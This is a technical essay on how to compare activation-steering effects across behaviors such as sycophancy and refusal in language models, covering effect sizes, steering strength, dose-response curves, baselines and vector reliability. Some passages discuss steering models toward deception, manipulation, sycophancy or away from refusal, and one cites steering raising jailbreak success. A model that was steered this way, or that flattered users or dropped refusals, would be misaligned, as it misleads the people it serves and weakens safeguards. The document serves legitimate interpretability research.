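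The yes-or-no score must also come from the same underlying quantity as the grade. Yang and colleagues use five trials of the antidepressant fluoxetine that reported both average symptom scores and the number of patients who responded to treatment. In one trial, the symptom scores give a $d$ of 0.14, while the response rates of 78% and 62.5% convert to 0.42. That trial defined response by a clinician's separate rating of improvement, not by a cutoff on the symptom score. Chance could account for some of the gap, but the two outcomes may have measured different things. A classifier that detects harmful compliance and a judge that grades how firmly a model refuses could give different effect sizes for the same reason.

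The converted figure is in units of the spread among replies, so it can reasonably be compared with a $d$ that uses the unsteered or pooled standard deviation, but not with $d_z$. Chinn notes that standardized effects are comparable only if the studies have similar variation, and a set of harmful requests may vary more or less than a set of sycophancy prompts.

### The 50-behavior study

In one of the broadest comparisons of graded steering effects, Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors in five categories and tested each behavior on 1,000 prompts. They built each vector by contrasting five prompts that elicit the behavior with five that elicit its opposite or a neutral response, pairing each prompt with 20 questions. They then added the vector at layer 15. GPT-4.1 graded every reply from 0 to 100 for the behavior, using a behavior-specific rubric, and separately for coherence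 and relevance. For comparison, the researchers also prompted the same model with "You are" followed by a description of the persona.

| Category | Steering | Prompting the same model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 | +2.9 |
| Misalignment behaviors | 71.3 | 69.4 | +1.9 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 | −37.7 |

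In the fifth category, style and formatting, steering worked well for double spacing but often worked poorly for writing in capital letters. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can adjust a model's dispositions but cannot supply the knowledge needed to impersonate Marie Curie.

Each row of the table compares steering with prompting on the same rubrics, so the table supports a claim about the two methods. The gap is large for public figures. The model can evidently produce a convincing Curie when prompted, so the vector's failure is not due to a lack of ability in the model. The leads of 2.9 and 1.9 points for the other two categories are too small to mean much without a measure of uncertainty.

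Bas and Novak report no unsteered scores, so their results don't show whether personality traits are easier to steer than public figures. After steering, personality traits scored 90.8 and public figures 51.4, a difference of 39.4 points. If personality traits also started more than 39.4 points higher, which is quite possible for a chat model, steering moved public figures further. For example, if personality traits started at 70 and public figures at 5, the gains would be 20.8 and 46.4 points.

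The interval test supports the ranking even less. Personality traits would keep their lead on every shared scale only if their unsteered average were no higher than that of public figures, which is hard to believe. The separate rubrics would also have to share a scale.

Misalignment behaviors may be underrated for the same reason. If the unsteered model rarely deceived or manipulated anyone, a steered average of 71.3 would mean a very large change, perhaps the largest of any category. Bas and Novak call these behaviors among the most steerable, citing a gain of more than 60 points for hallucination. But they measured that gain against prompting, so it could also mean that the prompt was bad at making the model hallucinate.

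The missing unsteered baselines also weaken a negative result from Bas and Novak. Across the 50 behaviors, the separation between positive and negative examples hardly correlated with the steered score (r = −0.045), and they infer that separation does not predict success. But if unsteered scores varied widely, separation could still correlate with how much steering changed the score.

In these experiments, steered replies were much less coherent and relevant than prompted ones. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models (the second was GPT-4.1). The judge graded the behavior separately, so a reply could score well on it while ignoring the question. Bas and Novak average these scores over all behaviors, so we can't tell whether steering did less damage for personality traits,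 where the behavior score was high, than for public figures, where it was low.

The paper's results also rank the categories inconsistently. In the experiment that varied steering strength, scores rose and then fell, and persona archetypes and style cues peaked higher than personality traits. In the main comparison, personality traits scored far higher than persona archetypes. Different steering strengths might explain this, but the paper does not reconcile the two rankings. Also, the prompted model is Llama 2 70B in one chart's caption but Llama 3.1 8B in the text.

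Bas and Novak posted a revised version in January 2026 under the title *What Can We Actually Steer?*. It reports the same results and still doesn't include unsteered scores. It would be easy to fill this gap by running the unsteered model on the same 1,000 prompts per behavior, having the same judge grade the replies, and publishing the individual scores so that others can calculate whichever measure they need.

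## Setting steering strength fairly

The size of any steering effect depends on how strongly the researcher steers. In the constructed example, stronger steering might have reduced sycophantic agreement to 10% instead of 30%, or it might have produced gibberish. The researcher therefore needs a rule for choosing the two strengths, and the right rule depends on what "works better" means in the comparison.

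### Why equal coefficients are not equal doses

Rescaling all the vectors to the same length, as Raj does, removes one source of unequal doses, but activations also differ in size between models. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) measured the average length of the activations at a middle layer in four models of similar size. It was 9.4 in Llama-3.1-8B, 10.4 in Mistral-7B, 267.1 in Qwen2.5-7B and 403.3 in Gemma-2-9B. A vector of length 5 is more than half as long as a typical activation in the Llama model, but about 1% as long as one in Gemma.

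Activation size also changes with depth, so the problem can arise within a single model. In Llama 3.1 8B, Raj's search selected layer 16 for sycophancy and layer 13 for refusal, and the same coefficient may not be an equally strong push relative to activation size at both layers.

The coefficient needed also depends on how the vector was made. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, compared vectors made by averaging differences with vectors taken from a trained classifier. In two of their three models, the classifier's vectors needed coefficients about 20 times as large for a comparable effect.

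Finally, the total amount of steering depends on how many tokens receive the vector. Bhandari and Wade found that accuracy stayed flat at every strength when they steered only the last token of a multiple-choice question, but fell from 0.80 to 0.36 when they steered every token.

### What to hold equal

| What the researcher equalizes | What the comparison shows | Meaning of "works better" it serves |
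|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | The effect of adding each vector the same number of times | Usually none, because the coefficient has no common size |
| Share of activation size | The effect of equally large pushes | Steering shifts the underlying tendency further |
| Loss of coherence or ability | The effect available at a given cost | Steering produces the same shift with less damage |
| Nothing (each behavior gets its own best strength) | The best result a user could get | Steering prevents more bad replies, or achieves more of the possible improvement |

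To equalize the share of activation size, the researcher divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of the activations at that layer:

$$\eta=\frac{|\lambda|\,\lVert v\rVert}{r}$$

Here $r$ is that typical length, averaged over unsteered activations. Raj reports this share for every setting. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the vector to each token's own activation, so every token gets the same relative push.

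Equal shares are a sensible default, but they don't guarantee equal disturbance. In bamdad's tests, the best share for making text more formal was at most 0.055 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.197 in Llama-3.1-8B. At a share of 0.284, Qwen's accuracy fell to zero on both an exam benchmark and a set of school math problems, while Llama's fell from 0.58 to 0.36 on the exam benchmark and from 0.56 to 0.37 on the math problems. Likewise, the same share may leave the text intact for one behavior and ruin it for another.

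Equalizing the damage deals with this directly. Raj's limits on losses in three benchmarks equalize it only roughly, because steering two behaviors under the same 3-point limit can lower scores by different amounts within that limit. The benchmarks also measure only part of the damage. At the settings chosen under the 3-point limit, accuracy on math problems outside the three benchmarks fell by 10.2 points on average, although with only 64 problems, most of the individual drops could have been due to chance.

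A comparison can instead hold the effect equal and measure the damage. Bhandari and Wade did this for original and compressed versions of the same models. They found the steering strengths that made each version's text equally positive or negative, then compared how much math accuracy each version lost. The loss differed between the 8-bit and original versions by about one percentage point, with an interval that included zero.

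This works well for two versions of one model because "equally positive" means the same thing in both. Sycophancy and refusal have no common scale like this, so the researcher needs an effect measure before setting the steering strength.

Giving each behavior its own best strength avoids this problem and matches what a company would do. But the highest of several noisy results is too high on average. Suppose steering has no effect and the true rate is 50% at every strength. With 200 prompts per strength, the highest of five independently measured rates would average about 54%, and the highest of 20 about 57%, so a behavior tested at more strengths would appear to respond better to steering.

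The remedy is to choose the strength on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another. Raj did this for 109 settings, and the average gain in answer probability was 0.125 on the questions used to choose the strength and 0.124 on new ones. The number of strengths tested should still be similar for both behaviors, since a finer search is more likely to find a good one.

A researcher can also choose a separate strength for each prompt. Fan and colleagues do this to get an upper limit on the success rate, counting a prompt as a success if any of up to 45 strengths works. The resulting success rate is not comparable with another behavior's rate at one fixed strength, because the search gives each prompt many chances to succeed.

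### How the effect changes with strength

In the simplest case, the effect follows an S-curve: it changes little at first, then rises steeply and levels off. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the damage grows differently. Near zero, the model's error in predicting ordinary text rises with the square of the strength, so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the damage. At very high strengths, the damage levels off too.

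When a score counts only usable replies, it usually rises with steering strength and then falls. Fan and colleagues steered three small models toward 150 concepts on 50 prompts, producing 1.4 million replies. A judge model sorted the replies into three groups: those that lacked the concept, those that answered the prompt and showed the concept, and those that no longer addressed the prompt coherently because steering was too strong. The researchers excluded prompt-concept pairs that already succeeded without steering, so that a high base rate would not be mistaken for a steering effect.

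As strength increased, the share of successes rose and then fell in every model. The range of strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts. Some went from too little steering to too much within a narrow range, while others changed slowly. Prompts also had an effect, but a smaller one.

These differences make the study's ranking of concepts harder to interpret. In Gemma-2-2B with averaged vectors, steering succeeded 12% of the time for surface features such as emojis, 30% for features such as asking a clarifying question, and 27% for personas and topics. Fan and colleagues infer that steering vectors capture surface features less well. But the percentages appear to average over all the strengths tested, so a concept with a narrow usable range would score low even if steering worked well at its best strength. In Bas and Novak's data, style and formatting had some of the highest peak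 scores, but those scores don't measure coherence, so the two findings may not conflict.

The peak also depends on how many examples the researcher used to build the vector. In Bas and Novak's test of a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while vectors built from more examples kept improving at higher ones. If the sycophancy vector comes from 900 examples and the refusal vector from 275, as in Raj's data, a coefficient that suits the sycophancy vector may be too strong for the refusal vector.

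Testing a full range of strengths for every behavior takes a lot of compute. To reduce this, Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the model's activations during the first six tokens of a reply. They used it to decide which strengths to try and found about 98% of the successes that an exhaustive search found, while generating about 11% as many tokens.

### Why a slope over fixed coefficients can misrank behaviors

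If two behaviors peak at different strengths, the range of coefficients can decide which has the steeper slope. In this invented example, the scores are the percentage of successful replies:

| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior A | 0 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 10 |
| Behavior B | 0 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 50 |

The slope fitted to all five strengths is 0 points per unit for A and 13 for B, so A seems not to respond to steering. The slope fitted to strengths 0 to 2 is 40 for A and 7.5 for B. The slopes alone don't show that A does better at its best strength or that B may not have reached its peak.

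Slopes are ambiguous even when neither curve turns down. Suppose both behaviors follow curves of the same shape, $E\,g(\lambda/m)$, where $E$ is the maximum effect and $m$ sets the strength needed to reach a given fraction of it. The slope at zero is $E\,g'(0)/m$, which doubles if $E$ doubles or $m$ halves. A steeper slope can therefore mean that steering can achieve a larger effect, or only that it needs less strength to achieve the same effect.

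The problem is probably milder for log-odds on two-option questions, where the response is closer to a straight line at low strengths. According to Pinto, the overall trends stayed much the same when Tan and colleagues recalculated their steerability slopes over other ranges of coefficients.

### Half-effect doses in chat and agent settings

Pinto's study of chat and agent settings shows how to separate the required strength from the maximum effect. In chat, the model answers a single request. In the agent setting, it gets the same request in a format where it reasons, calls tools and reads the results over several turns. Pinto added the same refusal vector at the same layer in both settings, using up to 200 requests per comparison. The study covers eight combinations of model and steering direction, which Pinto calls cells. This account concentrates on the five that steer toward refusal.

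For each setting, Pinto fitted a four-parameter logistic curve, which in its usual form is

$$y(\lambda)=y_0+\frac{y_{\max}-y_0}{1+(m/\lambda)^k}$$

The parameters are the response without steering ($y_0$), the plateau ($y_{\max}$), the steepness ($k$) and the half-effect dose ($m$), also called the EC50. At $\lambda=m$ the denominator is 2, so the response is halfway between $y_0$ and $y_{\max}$.

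Pinto compares the settings by the log ratio of their half-effect doses:

$$\Lambda=\ln\frac{m_{\text{agent}}}{m_{\text{chat}}}$$

A negative value means the agent setting needs weaker steering to reach half of its effect. The ratio has no unit, which matters because the strengths Pinto tested went up to 4,096 in Gemma but no higher than 77 in the other models.

| Model, steered toward refusal | Half-effect dose in chat | Half-effect dose as agent | Agent dose as share of chat dose | Log ratio |
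|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% | +0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% | −0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% | −0.01 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% | −0.48 |

The half-effect dose fell by 886 units in Gemma and by 12 in Qwen2.5-7B, but the proportional drops were nearly identical. The difference in Qwen2.5-3B was small enough to be due to chance.

An earlier study by Pinto compared steering in the agent and chat settings by dividing its effect in the first by its effect in the second at the same strength. A ratio above 1 was supposed to mean that the agent setting amplifies steering in that model. When Pinto recalculated the ratio at every strength, it crossed 1 in all five cells where the test was possible. In Llama the ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11, and in Qwen2.5-7B, steered toward refusal, from 10.05 down to 0.84. The agent setting could therefore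 appear to amplify or weaken steering in the same model, depending on the strength.

Most of this movement follows from arithmetic. If two curves have the same plateau and a steepness of 3, but half-effect doses of 10 and 20, the first effect is 7.2 times the second at a strength of 5 and only 1.1 times the second at a strength of 40. If the plateaus also differ slightly, the ratio can cross 1.

For the same reason, the ratio can be near 1 even when there are opposite changes. The ratio was 1.00 in Llama at a strength of 9 and 1.04 in Qwen2.5-7B at a strength of 53, although the agent setting required stronger steering in Llama and weaker steering in Qwen.

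### The cell that collapsed

Pinto excluded the fifth cell that steered toward refusal, in OLMo-2-7B, although its fitted half-effect dose rose from 16.7 in chat to 37.1 as an agent. In the agent setting, the measured response reached 0.995 at a strength of 30 and fell to about zero at 43. Only 23% of the replies were coherent at 30, and 1% at 43. The fitted curve followed this fall and put the half-effect dose in the middle of it. The measured response first passed halfway at a lower strength in the agent setting than in chat.

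The exclusion weakened Pinto's argument that the dose can shift in either direction, since it left Llama as the only clear example of an increase. It was still the right decision, because a half-effect dose located in a collapse reflects the collapse rather than the intended steering effect.

The value of 0.995 is also misleading as a maximum effect. Pinto fitted the curves only to coherent replies, so 0.995 means that nearly all of the coherent replies were refusals. Coherent refusals made up at most 23% of all replies.

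Bhandari and Wade had a similar problem when they steered models toward shorter answers. Strong steering produced empty replies, so the largest effect was an answer length near zero. A strength chosen to give half of that effect could be one at which the model was already failing. After they excluded strengths at which more than 10% of replies failed, steering shortened answers by at most 12% to 30%, depending on the model.

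### What Pinto's results leave open

The claim that shifts go both ways depends on one model, Llama. Its increase is statistically clear when the fit uses every strength, but not under a stricter rule that drops the highest strengths. The screening process also made increases harder to detect than decreases, so the results don't show how common increases are. Pinto rejects the idea that the agent curve is the chat curve moved sideways, because in three of five cells the size of the shift depended on the level of response.

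The cause of the shifts is also unknown. Activations were 9% to 14% smaller in the agent setting, which would make the same vector relatively stronger in every model, so this cannot explain why Llama needed more steering. The chat prompt contained a line encouraging compliance that the agent prompt lacked, so the comparison mixes two changes. Pinto planned but did not run an experiment that would edit the agent format while keeping the task the same.

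Pinto also checked whether activation size could provide a common unit for doses. Across the six cells that passed the main validity check, including two that steer away from refusal, the largest half-effect dose in chat was 479 times the smallest. Dividing by activation size reduced this to a factor of 21.7. Without Gemma, the factor would have been 2.7. The correction helps, but it can leave large differences in the doses needed.

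### From comparing settings to comparing behaviors

Pinto's main lesson applies equally to sycophancy and refusal. Comparing them at one steering strength cannot show whether one behavior needs less steering or has a larger maximum effect, so the researcher has to measure how each behavior changes across a range of strengths.

The log ratio of half-effect doses is harder to use across behaviors. Pinto used one vector in both settings, so the unit of strength canceled out. Sycophancy and refusal have different vectors, and the ratio changes if either vector becomes longer. Expressing both doses as shares of activation size solves the length problem but doesn't correct for differences in vector quality. If only the part of a vector along some effective direction changes the behavior, a vector at 60 degrees to that direction needs twice the strength of a perfectly aligned one. A high half-effect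 dose can therefore result from a poor vector rather than a behavior that is hard to steer.

Half of the maximum effect is also a different amount for each behavior. If steering can change sycophancy by at most 60 points and refusal by at most 10, the half-effect doses are the strengths that produce changes of 30 and 5 points. Refusal could have the lower dose only because 5 points is a smaller change. In Pinto's main comparisons, however, the half-maximum responses were nearly equal because the two plateaus differed by at most 0.013.

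The halfway point depends on the scale. If a rate rises from 5% to 50%, the halfway point is 27.5% in percentage points but 18.7% in log-odds, so the half-effect dose is lower in log-odds. Researchers should name the scale and, if the ranking is close, check it on both. Another option is to report the strength needed for one fixed change, such as a log odds ratio of 1, though this assumes that equal changes in log-odds are comparable.

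### Reporting the dose and the maximum separately

Pinto fits a curve only if the data include at least five strengths, the largest is at least four times the smallest, and the half-effect dose lies between the two. Only one of 25 pairs of chat and agent curves in the earlier study's data met this standard. A small pilot can locate the steep part of each curve, so that the full test doesn't use most of its prompts on the plateau.

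The researcher should measure coherence as well as the behavior at every strength. Before looking at the behavior scores, they should set the same coherence limit for both behaviors, such as at least 90% coherent replies, and mark the first strength that fails it. The fit should use only the strengths below that point. If the effect is still rising there, as it was for formality in bamdad's Llama test, the plateau and the half-effect dose are guesses, and it is better to report the largest effect observed and the strength that produced it.

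The maximum coherent effect should count an incoherent reply as a failure. This is especially important when steering is meant to reduce a behavior, because gibberish is neither sycophantic nor harmful. Suppose strong steering lowers sycophantic agreement from 50% to 10% but makes 40% of all replies incoherent. The share of replies that are both coherent and free of sycophancy is still 50%.

Each behavior then has two results, a half-effect dose as a share of activation size and a maximum coherent effect measured on new prompts. The two can rank behaviors differently. If sycophancy has the lower half-effect dose and refusal has the larger maximum coherent effect, weaker steering reaches half the effect for sycophancy, but steering can change refusal more while the output stays coherent.

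## Ruling out ceilings, answer formats and faulty vectors

Even with a carefully chosen effect measure and steering strength, a gap between the steering effects on sycophancy and refusal may have little to do with the behaviors themselves. For example, one set of prompts may start too close to the end of the scale, or one of the vectors may be faulty. A few extra runs of the model can check most of these explanations.

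### Matching prompts on base rate

The direct way to rule out headroom is to compare effects on prompts that start at the same rate. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, did this for two kinds of agreement in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each prompt told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation, stated an opinion and asked whether the model agreed. Each of 25 topics appeared twice, with opposite opinions. On seven topics, such as cats versus dogs, the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. Agreement with both sides is better evidence of sycophancy than agreement with one, which could be a stable preference. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, for example, but only 16% of the time with the reverse. Six other topics were settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth.

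Buchan then steered the model toward disagreement. Agreement with the sycophantic items started at 93.2% and fell by 88.9%, while agreement with true statements started at 95.7% and fell by 14.3%. Both had almost the same room to fall, so Buchan concludes that headroom does not explain the difference.

The gap also survives a change of scale. If the reductions are relative, they leave agreement at about 10% and 82%, and the log odds ratios are −4.8 and −1.6. (If they are percentage points, the first is −5.7.)

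However, matching near a ceiling is less reliable than it looks. The model agreed with three of the six true statements in all 20 trials of each, but its real rate of agreement with them could be 99% or 99.99%. From 99.99%, a shift of −4.8 would still leave agreement at about 99%. Still, the ceiling is probably not hiding an equal shift for facts, because two other true statements started at 95% and 83%, and the same shift would have taken them to about 14% and 4%. Even if the three at the ceiling had not moved, the average over these five statements would have dropped to about 64%, but it dropped only to 82%.

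The steered rates differ elsewhere in the paper. One passage gives a 20% reduction for facts, and in a test of several steering strengths, agreement is 9% for sycophantic items and 72% for facts. A likely reason is the sixth fact, about dinosaurs, which started at only 55%. Including it lowers the average starting rate for facts from 95.7% to 88.9%. The seven sycophantic topics in the same list average 89.9%, not 93.2%. With starting rates of 89.9% for sycophantic items and 88.9% for facts, and steered rates of 9% and 72%, the log odds ratios are −4.5 and −1.1. The interval for sycophantic items then contains the interval for facts, so the ranking passes the interval test.

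Buchan also found that the lower of a topic's two agreement rates predicted the size of the steering effect, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. But steering cannot reduce agreement with a side the model already rejects, so some of this correlation comes from limited headroom. One new topic, the ethics of zoos, is more informative because agreement had plenty of room to fall. The model agreed with one side 73% of the time and the other 87%, but the effect was 24% instead of the predicted 72%.

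Choosing sycophancy and refusal prompts so that each behavior occurs about 50% of the time before steering would keep both baselines away from 0% and 100%, but this requires a large pool of harmful requests if the model complies with only 5% of them.

### Prompts chosen on a noisy base rate

Choosing prompts by their measured base rate can make steering seem to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 harmful requests. The unsteered model complies 10% of the time with 900 of them and 50% of the time with the other 100. The researcher samples four replies to each request and keeps the requests with exactly two compliant replies, which seem to have a base rate of 50%. About 38 of the 100 are kept, but so are about 44 of the 900, by chance. The true compliance rate of the selected requests is 28%.

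If the researcher compares steered replies with the original four, a vector that does nothing will appear to lower compliance from 50% to 28%. This is regression to the mean. Prompts selected partly by luck will, on average, look less extreme the next time they are tested. The bias can differ between the two behaviors. If every sycophancy prompt has a true rate of 50%, the same screening introduces no bias for sycophancy, so a vector that does nothing will appear to reduce harmful compliance but not sycophancy.

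The baseline should therefore come from fresh replies, not from the ones used for screening. In the example, the fresh rate would be 28%, so the useless vector would show no effect. The fresh rate would also reveal that the prompts are not matched at 50%. Screening with more replies fixes this mismatch. If each request gets 20 replies and passes only when 8 to 12 of them comply, we would expect fewer than one of the 900 low-rate requests to pass.

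A model that always picks its most likely next token gives the same replies when rerun on the same prompts, so a fresh baseline requires random sampling or reworded prompts. Buchan sampled at random but seems to have used the same 20 trials to classify the topics and to measure their starting rates. That probably inflates the reduction for sycophantic items by a few points, which matters little when the gap is about 75 points.

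### Testing what should not change

A vector can lower a sycophancy score by making the model disagree with everything, so Buchan included true statements. A vector that removed only deference to the user would not have changed the model's agreement with those statements, but the vector Buchan tested made the model less willing to affirm that the Earth is round.

Reporting the shifts for sycophantic items and for facts separately is safer than treating their difference as the effect specific to sycophancy. Subtracting the shift for facts from the shift for sycophantic items gives −3.2 with Buchan's main figures, but this isolates the specific effect only if a general push toward disagreement affects both kinds of statement equally, which nobody has shown.

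A vector's specificity can also depend on the prompt's wording. In a smaller test at half the strength, with three facts and ten trials each, agreement with true statements fell from 100% to 97% under the casual prompt but to 70% under a neutral one. The neutral prompt had also reduced sycophantic agreement from 93% to 5% before any steering. A researcher who changes the wording to match base rates should therefore repeat the specificity test with the new prompt.

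*Playing Devil's Advocate* reports a more reassuring result for Qwen 3 32B, which it tested on eight true and eight false factual claims. The model answered all 16 correctly under the standard sycophancy vector and under vectors for playing a skeptic or a judge. But a model with a true error rate well over 10% could still get all 16 right, and the AI grader only checked that the right fact appeared in the reply. The skeptic vector made the model write "I must respectfully disagree" before correcting a false claim. The grader would have accepted the same opening in response to a true claim, as long as the reply included the right fact.

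For refusal, the counterpart is a set of harmless requests, preferably ones that sound a little like harmful ones, such as how to kill weeds. If steering toward refusal makes the model decline these too, the vector has made it generally reluctant. If the researcher steers toward compliance, harmless requests are a poor test because the model already answers nearly all of them. A better test is to ask questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether 17 is an even number, and see whether the model still says no. Buchan makes a similar point about false statements. Agreement that the Earth is flat started near zero, so the fact that it didn't fall was not evidence of precision.

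The sycophancy and refusal vectors should also each be tested on both behaviors. *Analysing the safety pitfalls of steering vectors* (2026), which Buchan cites, found that vectors for behaviors such as sycophancy can change how often attempts to bypass a model's safety training succeed. The size of the change depended on how closely the vector aligned with the model's refusal direction. Testing each vector on both behaviors would show whether the "sycophancy effect" and the "refusal effect" are partly the same effect.

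### Letters, written answers and free text

A vector built from multiple-choice questions may encode a preference for an answer letter as well as for a behavior. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* separates the two by keeping the vector fixed and reassigning the letters. In its main experiment, four models judged whether an act was taboo, normal or expected, and the vectors came from prompts that listed these judgments as options A, B and C. Steering from one judgment to another shifted the difference in log-likelihood between them by 4.63 on average, relative to random vectors.

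With the letters reassigned in five other ways, the shift toward the original letters was still 3.00 to 4.13, while the shift toward the original meanings ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. In this experiment the vectors followed the letters more than the meanings, which a test with only the original lettering could not have revealed. But on another set of moral judgments, the vectors followed the meanings more than the letters under all five reassignments. Averaging vectors built under every assignment of letters reduced the influence of the letters in all four models.

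As noted earlier, lettered choices and free text gave opposite verdicts on the published refusal and sycophancy vectors in the same study, which also tested written-out answers without letters. The effects in the two sizes of Llama 2 were:

| Behavior | Model | Lettered choices | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 |
| | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 |
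| | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 |

The lettered scores are changes in a log-likelihood difference, with a coefficient of 1. The free-text scores are changes on a judge's scale from 0 to 10, with a coefficient of 2. The two columns therefore can't be compared directly, but each can be read on its own. In free text, the average effect is −0.13 for refusal (interval −0.54 to 0.18) and +1.11 for sycophancy (interval 0.57 to 1.75).

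Swapping the two answer letters left the effects for refusal and hallucination at 0.94 to 1.10 times their original size, so the refusal vector favored the refusing answer rather than a particular letter. The study does not calculate this ratio for written-out answers, because their likelihoods are on a different scale. It also does not interpret the letter-swap ratio for sycophancy, because the original effect was not reliably positive and a ratio with a denominator near zero means little.

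A floor or ceiling could still explain the null result for refusal in free text. For GPT-5.1, one of the three judge models, the change in score was exactly 0.00 with an interval of zero width, which suggests that its score did not change on any prompt. Every reply may already have been at one end of the scale, or the vector may have had no effect. The unsteered scores would help distinguish these two explanations.

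A new format also needs a test without steering, to check that the model understands it. The study's plan was to use nonsense words as answer codes for the Llama 2 models. When asked what the codes meant, the models were right only 71% and 75% of the time, so the results with codes did not count as evidence about behavior.

Letter bias can distort the base rate as well as the effect. If the sycophantic answer is A on half the questions, a model that always picks A scores 50%. That score doesn't measure sycophancy, even though it looks like a perfect base rate for matching. Tan and colleagues also found letter biases. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Gemma 2 27B had a 93% bias toward option A, so the experiment showed every question in both orders. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter score that gives credit only if the model chooses the right answer in both orders,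 so a model that always picks A scores zero.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) combine several of these precautions. They balanced the answer letters when they built their sycophancy vectors, and they discarded any steering strength at which the total probability of the two valid answers fell below half its unsteered value. They then tested the vectors on 20 free-text prompts that stated mistaken beliefs. Steering upward raised a judge's sycophancy score from 23.0 to 49.5 in SmolLM3 but only from 27.2 to 28.0 in OLMo 3. Steering downward lowered the score by 11.0 points in OLMo 3 and by 6.2 in SmolLM3, but with so few prompts, the difference between these two reductions could easily be chance.

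Scoring free text can also introduce errors. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) measured how often small models give up a correct answer when the user objects. Compared with a judge model's scores, searching the reply for the correct answer underestimated the rate by about 18 percentage points in one model and 24 in the other. A reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains "Mars", so the search counts it as correct. A scoring rule that works for refusals may therefore fail on sycophancy.

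### An early attempt with likelihoods

Pres and colleagues warned about answer formats in 2024. In one example, a vector for corrigibility made Llama 2 7B accept a change to its programming when the prompt listed two options. When they removed the options, the model replied that it could not change without authorization.

To get closer to free text without relying on a single sampled reply, they had GPT-4 write two continuations for each open-ended prompt, one that matched the behavior and one that opposed it. They measured how steering changed the log-likelihood of each kind, after rescaling. They also concentrated on the cases where the unsteered model leaned least toward the behavior, so that answers it already favored would not dominate the result. These are the results for the 25% of continuations where that preference was weakest:

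| Vector | Rise in matching answers | Fall in opposing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Against hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Toward hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Myopia (preferring quick rewards) | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Sycophancy | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Keeping the columns separate is useful. The myopia vector has the largest figure in the second column, but its net effect on the model's preference was only 0.03 because it made both kinds of answer less likely.

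The last row shows that the sycophancy vector hardly affected the model's preference for the truth. Pres and colleagues built sets of answers for truthfulness, myopia and corrigibility, and tested the sycophancy vector on truthful and hallucinated sentences. The row is therefore a result about the vector's specificity, not evidence that sycophancy is hard to steer.

Their choice of cases also has a weakness. A vector that only flattened the model's preferences would look successful, because it would raise the least likely matching answers and lower the most likely opposing ones. Running a random vector through the same test would show how much of the score comes from this flattening.

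### Extracting the vector again

If one behavior barely responds to steering, the vector may be faulty. bamdad found that a formality vector had almost no effect in Mistral-7B. The unsteered score was already 4.83 out of 5, which left little room to steer upward, but steering downward hardly worked either. bamdad then rebuilt the vector from different 70% subsamples of the 69 example pairs and compared the results by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The three comparisons gave −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69, so the vector's direction depended heavily on which pairs were sampled. A sentiment vector in the same model had a cosine of 0.95 and steered well. The weak formality result was therefore not evidence that formality is hard to steer in Mistral.

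bamdad calls the formality vector noise. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have cosines near zero, though, so −0.81 and 0.69 look more like a partly shared axis whose sign keeps flipping. The vector is useless for steering in either case.

Overlapping subsamples make a vector look more stable than it is. Even if a vector is an average of differences that are pure noise, two random 90% subsamples will give a cosine of about 0.9, and two 70% subsamples about 0.7, because they share most of their pairs. These figures don't apply exactly to bamdad's vectors, which come from principal component analysis, but a cosine of 0.64 for formality in Qwen at 70% is weak evidence that the vector is stable.

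Splitting the pairs into two halves with no overlap avoids this, since pure noise then gives a cosine near zero. If the errors in different pairs are independent, the cosine $c$ between the two half-vectors also gives an estimate of how well the full vector aligns with the one that unlimited data would produce:

$$\text{alignment}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2c}{1+c}}$$

Suppose the halves have a cosine of 0.95 for sycophancy and 0.30 for refusal. The full vectors then have cosines of about 0.99 and 0.68 with their ideal directions. At equal length, the refusal vector pushes about 31% less along its ideal direction than the sycophancy vector does along its own, which could make refusal look harder to steer. More example pairs would reduce the problem.

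Fewer pairs are needed when their activation differences point in similar directions, because even a few then give a stable average. Braun found that steering is also more reliable for behaviors whose pairs align in this way. *CircuitSteer* (2026), which builds vectors by another method, drew examples twice from the same pools and reported an average cosine between the resulting vectors of 0.97 for sycophancy and 0.90 for toxicity.

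A vector can be stable across halves of the data and still be wrong, because a flaw shared by every pair, such as an answer letter that always goes with the behavior, will appear in both halves. Yang and colleagues therefore built a second sycophancy vector from a different dataset, and its cosine similarity with the first was 0.89 to 0.96. Both datasets describe a person and then ask for an opinion, so this doesn't rule out a flaw in the format they share.

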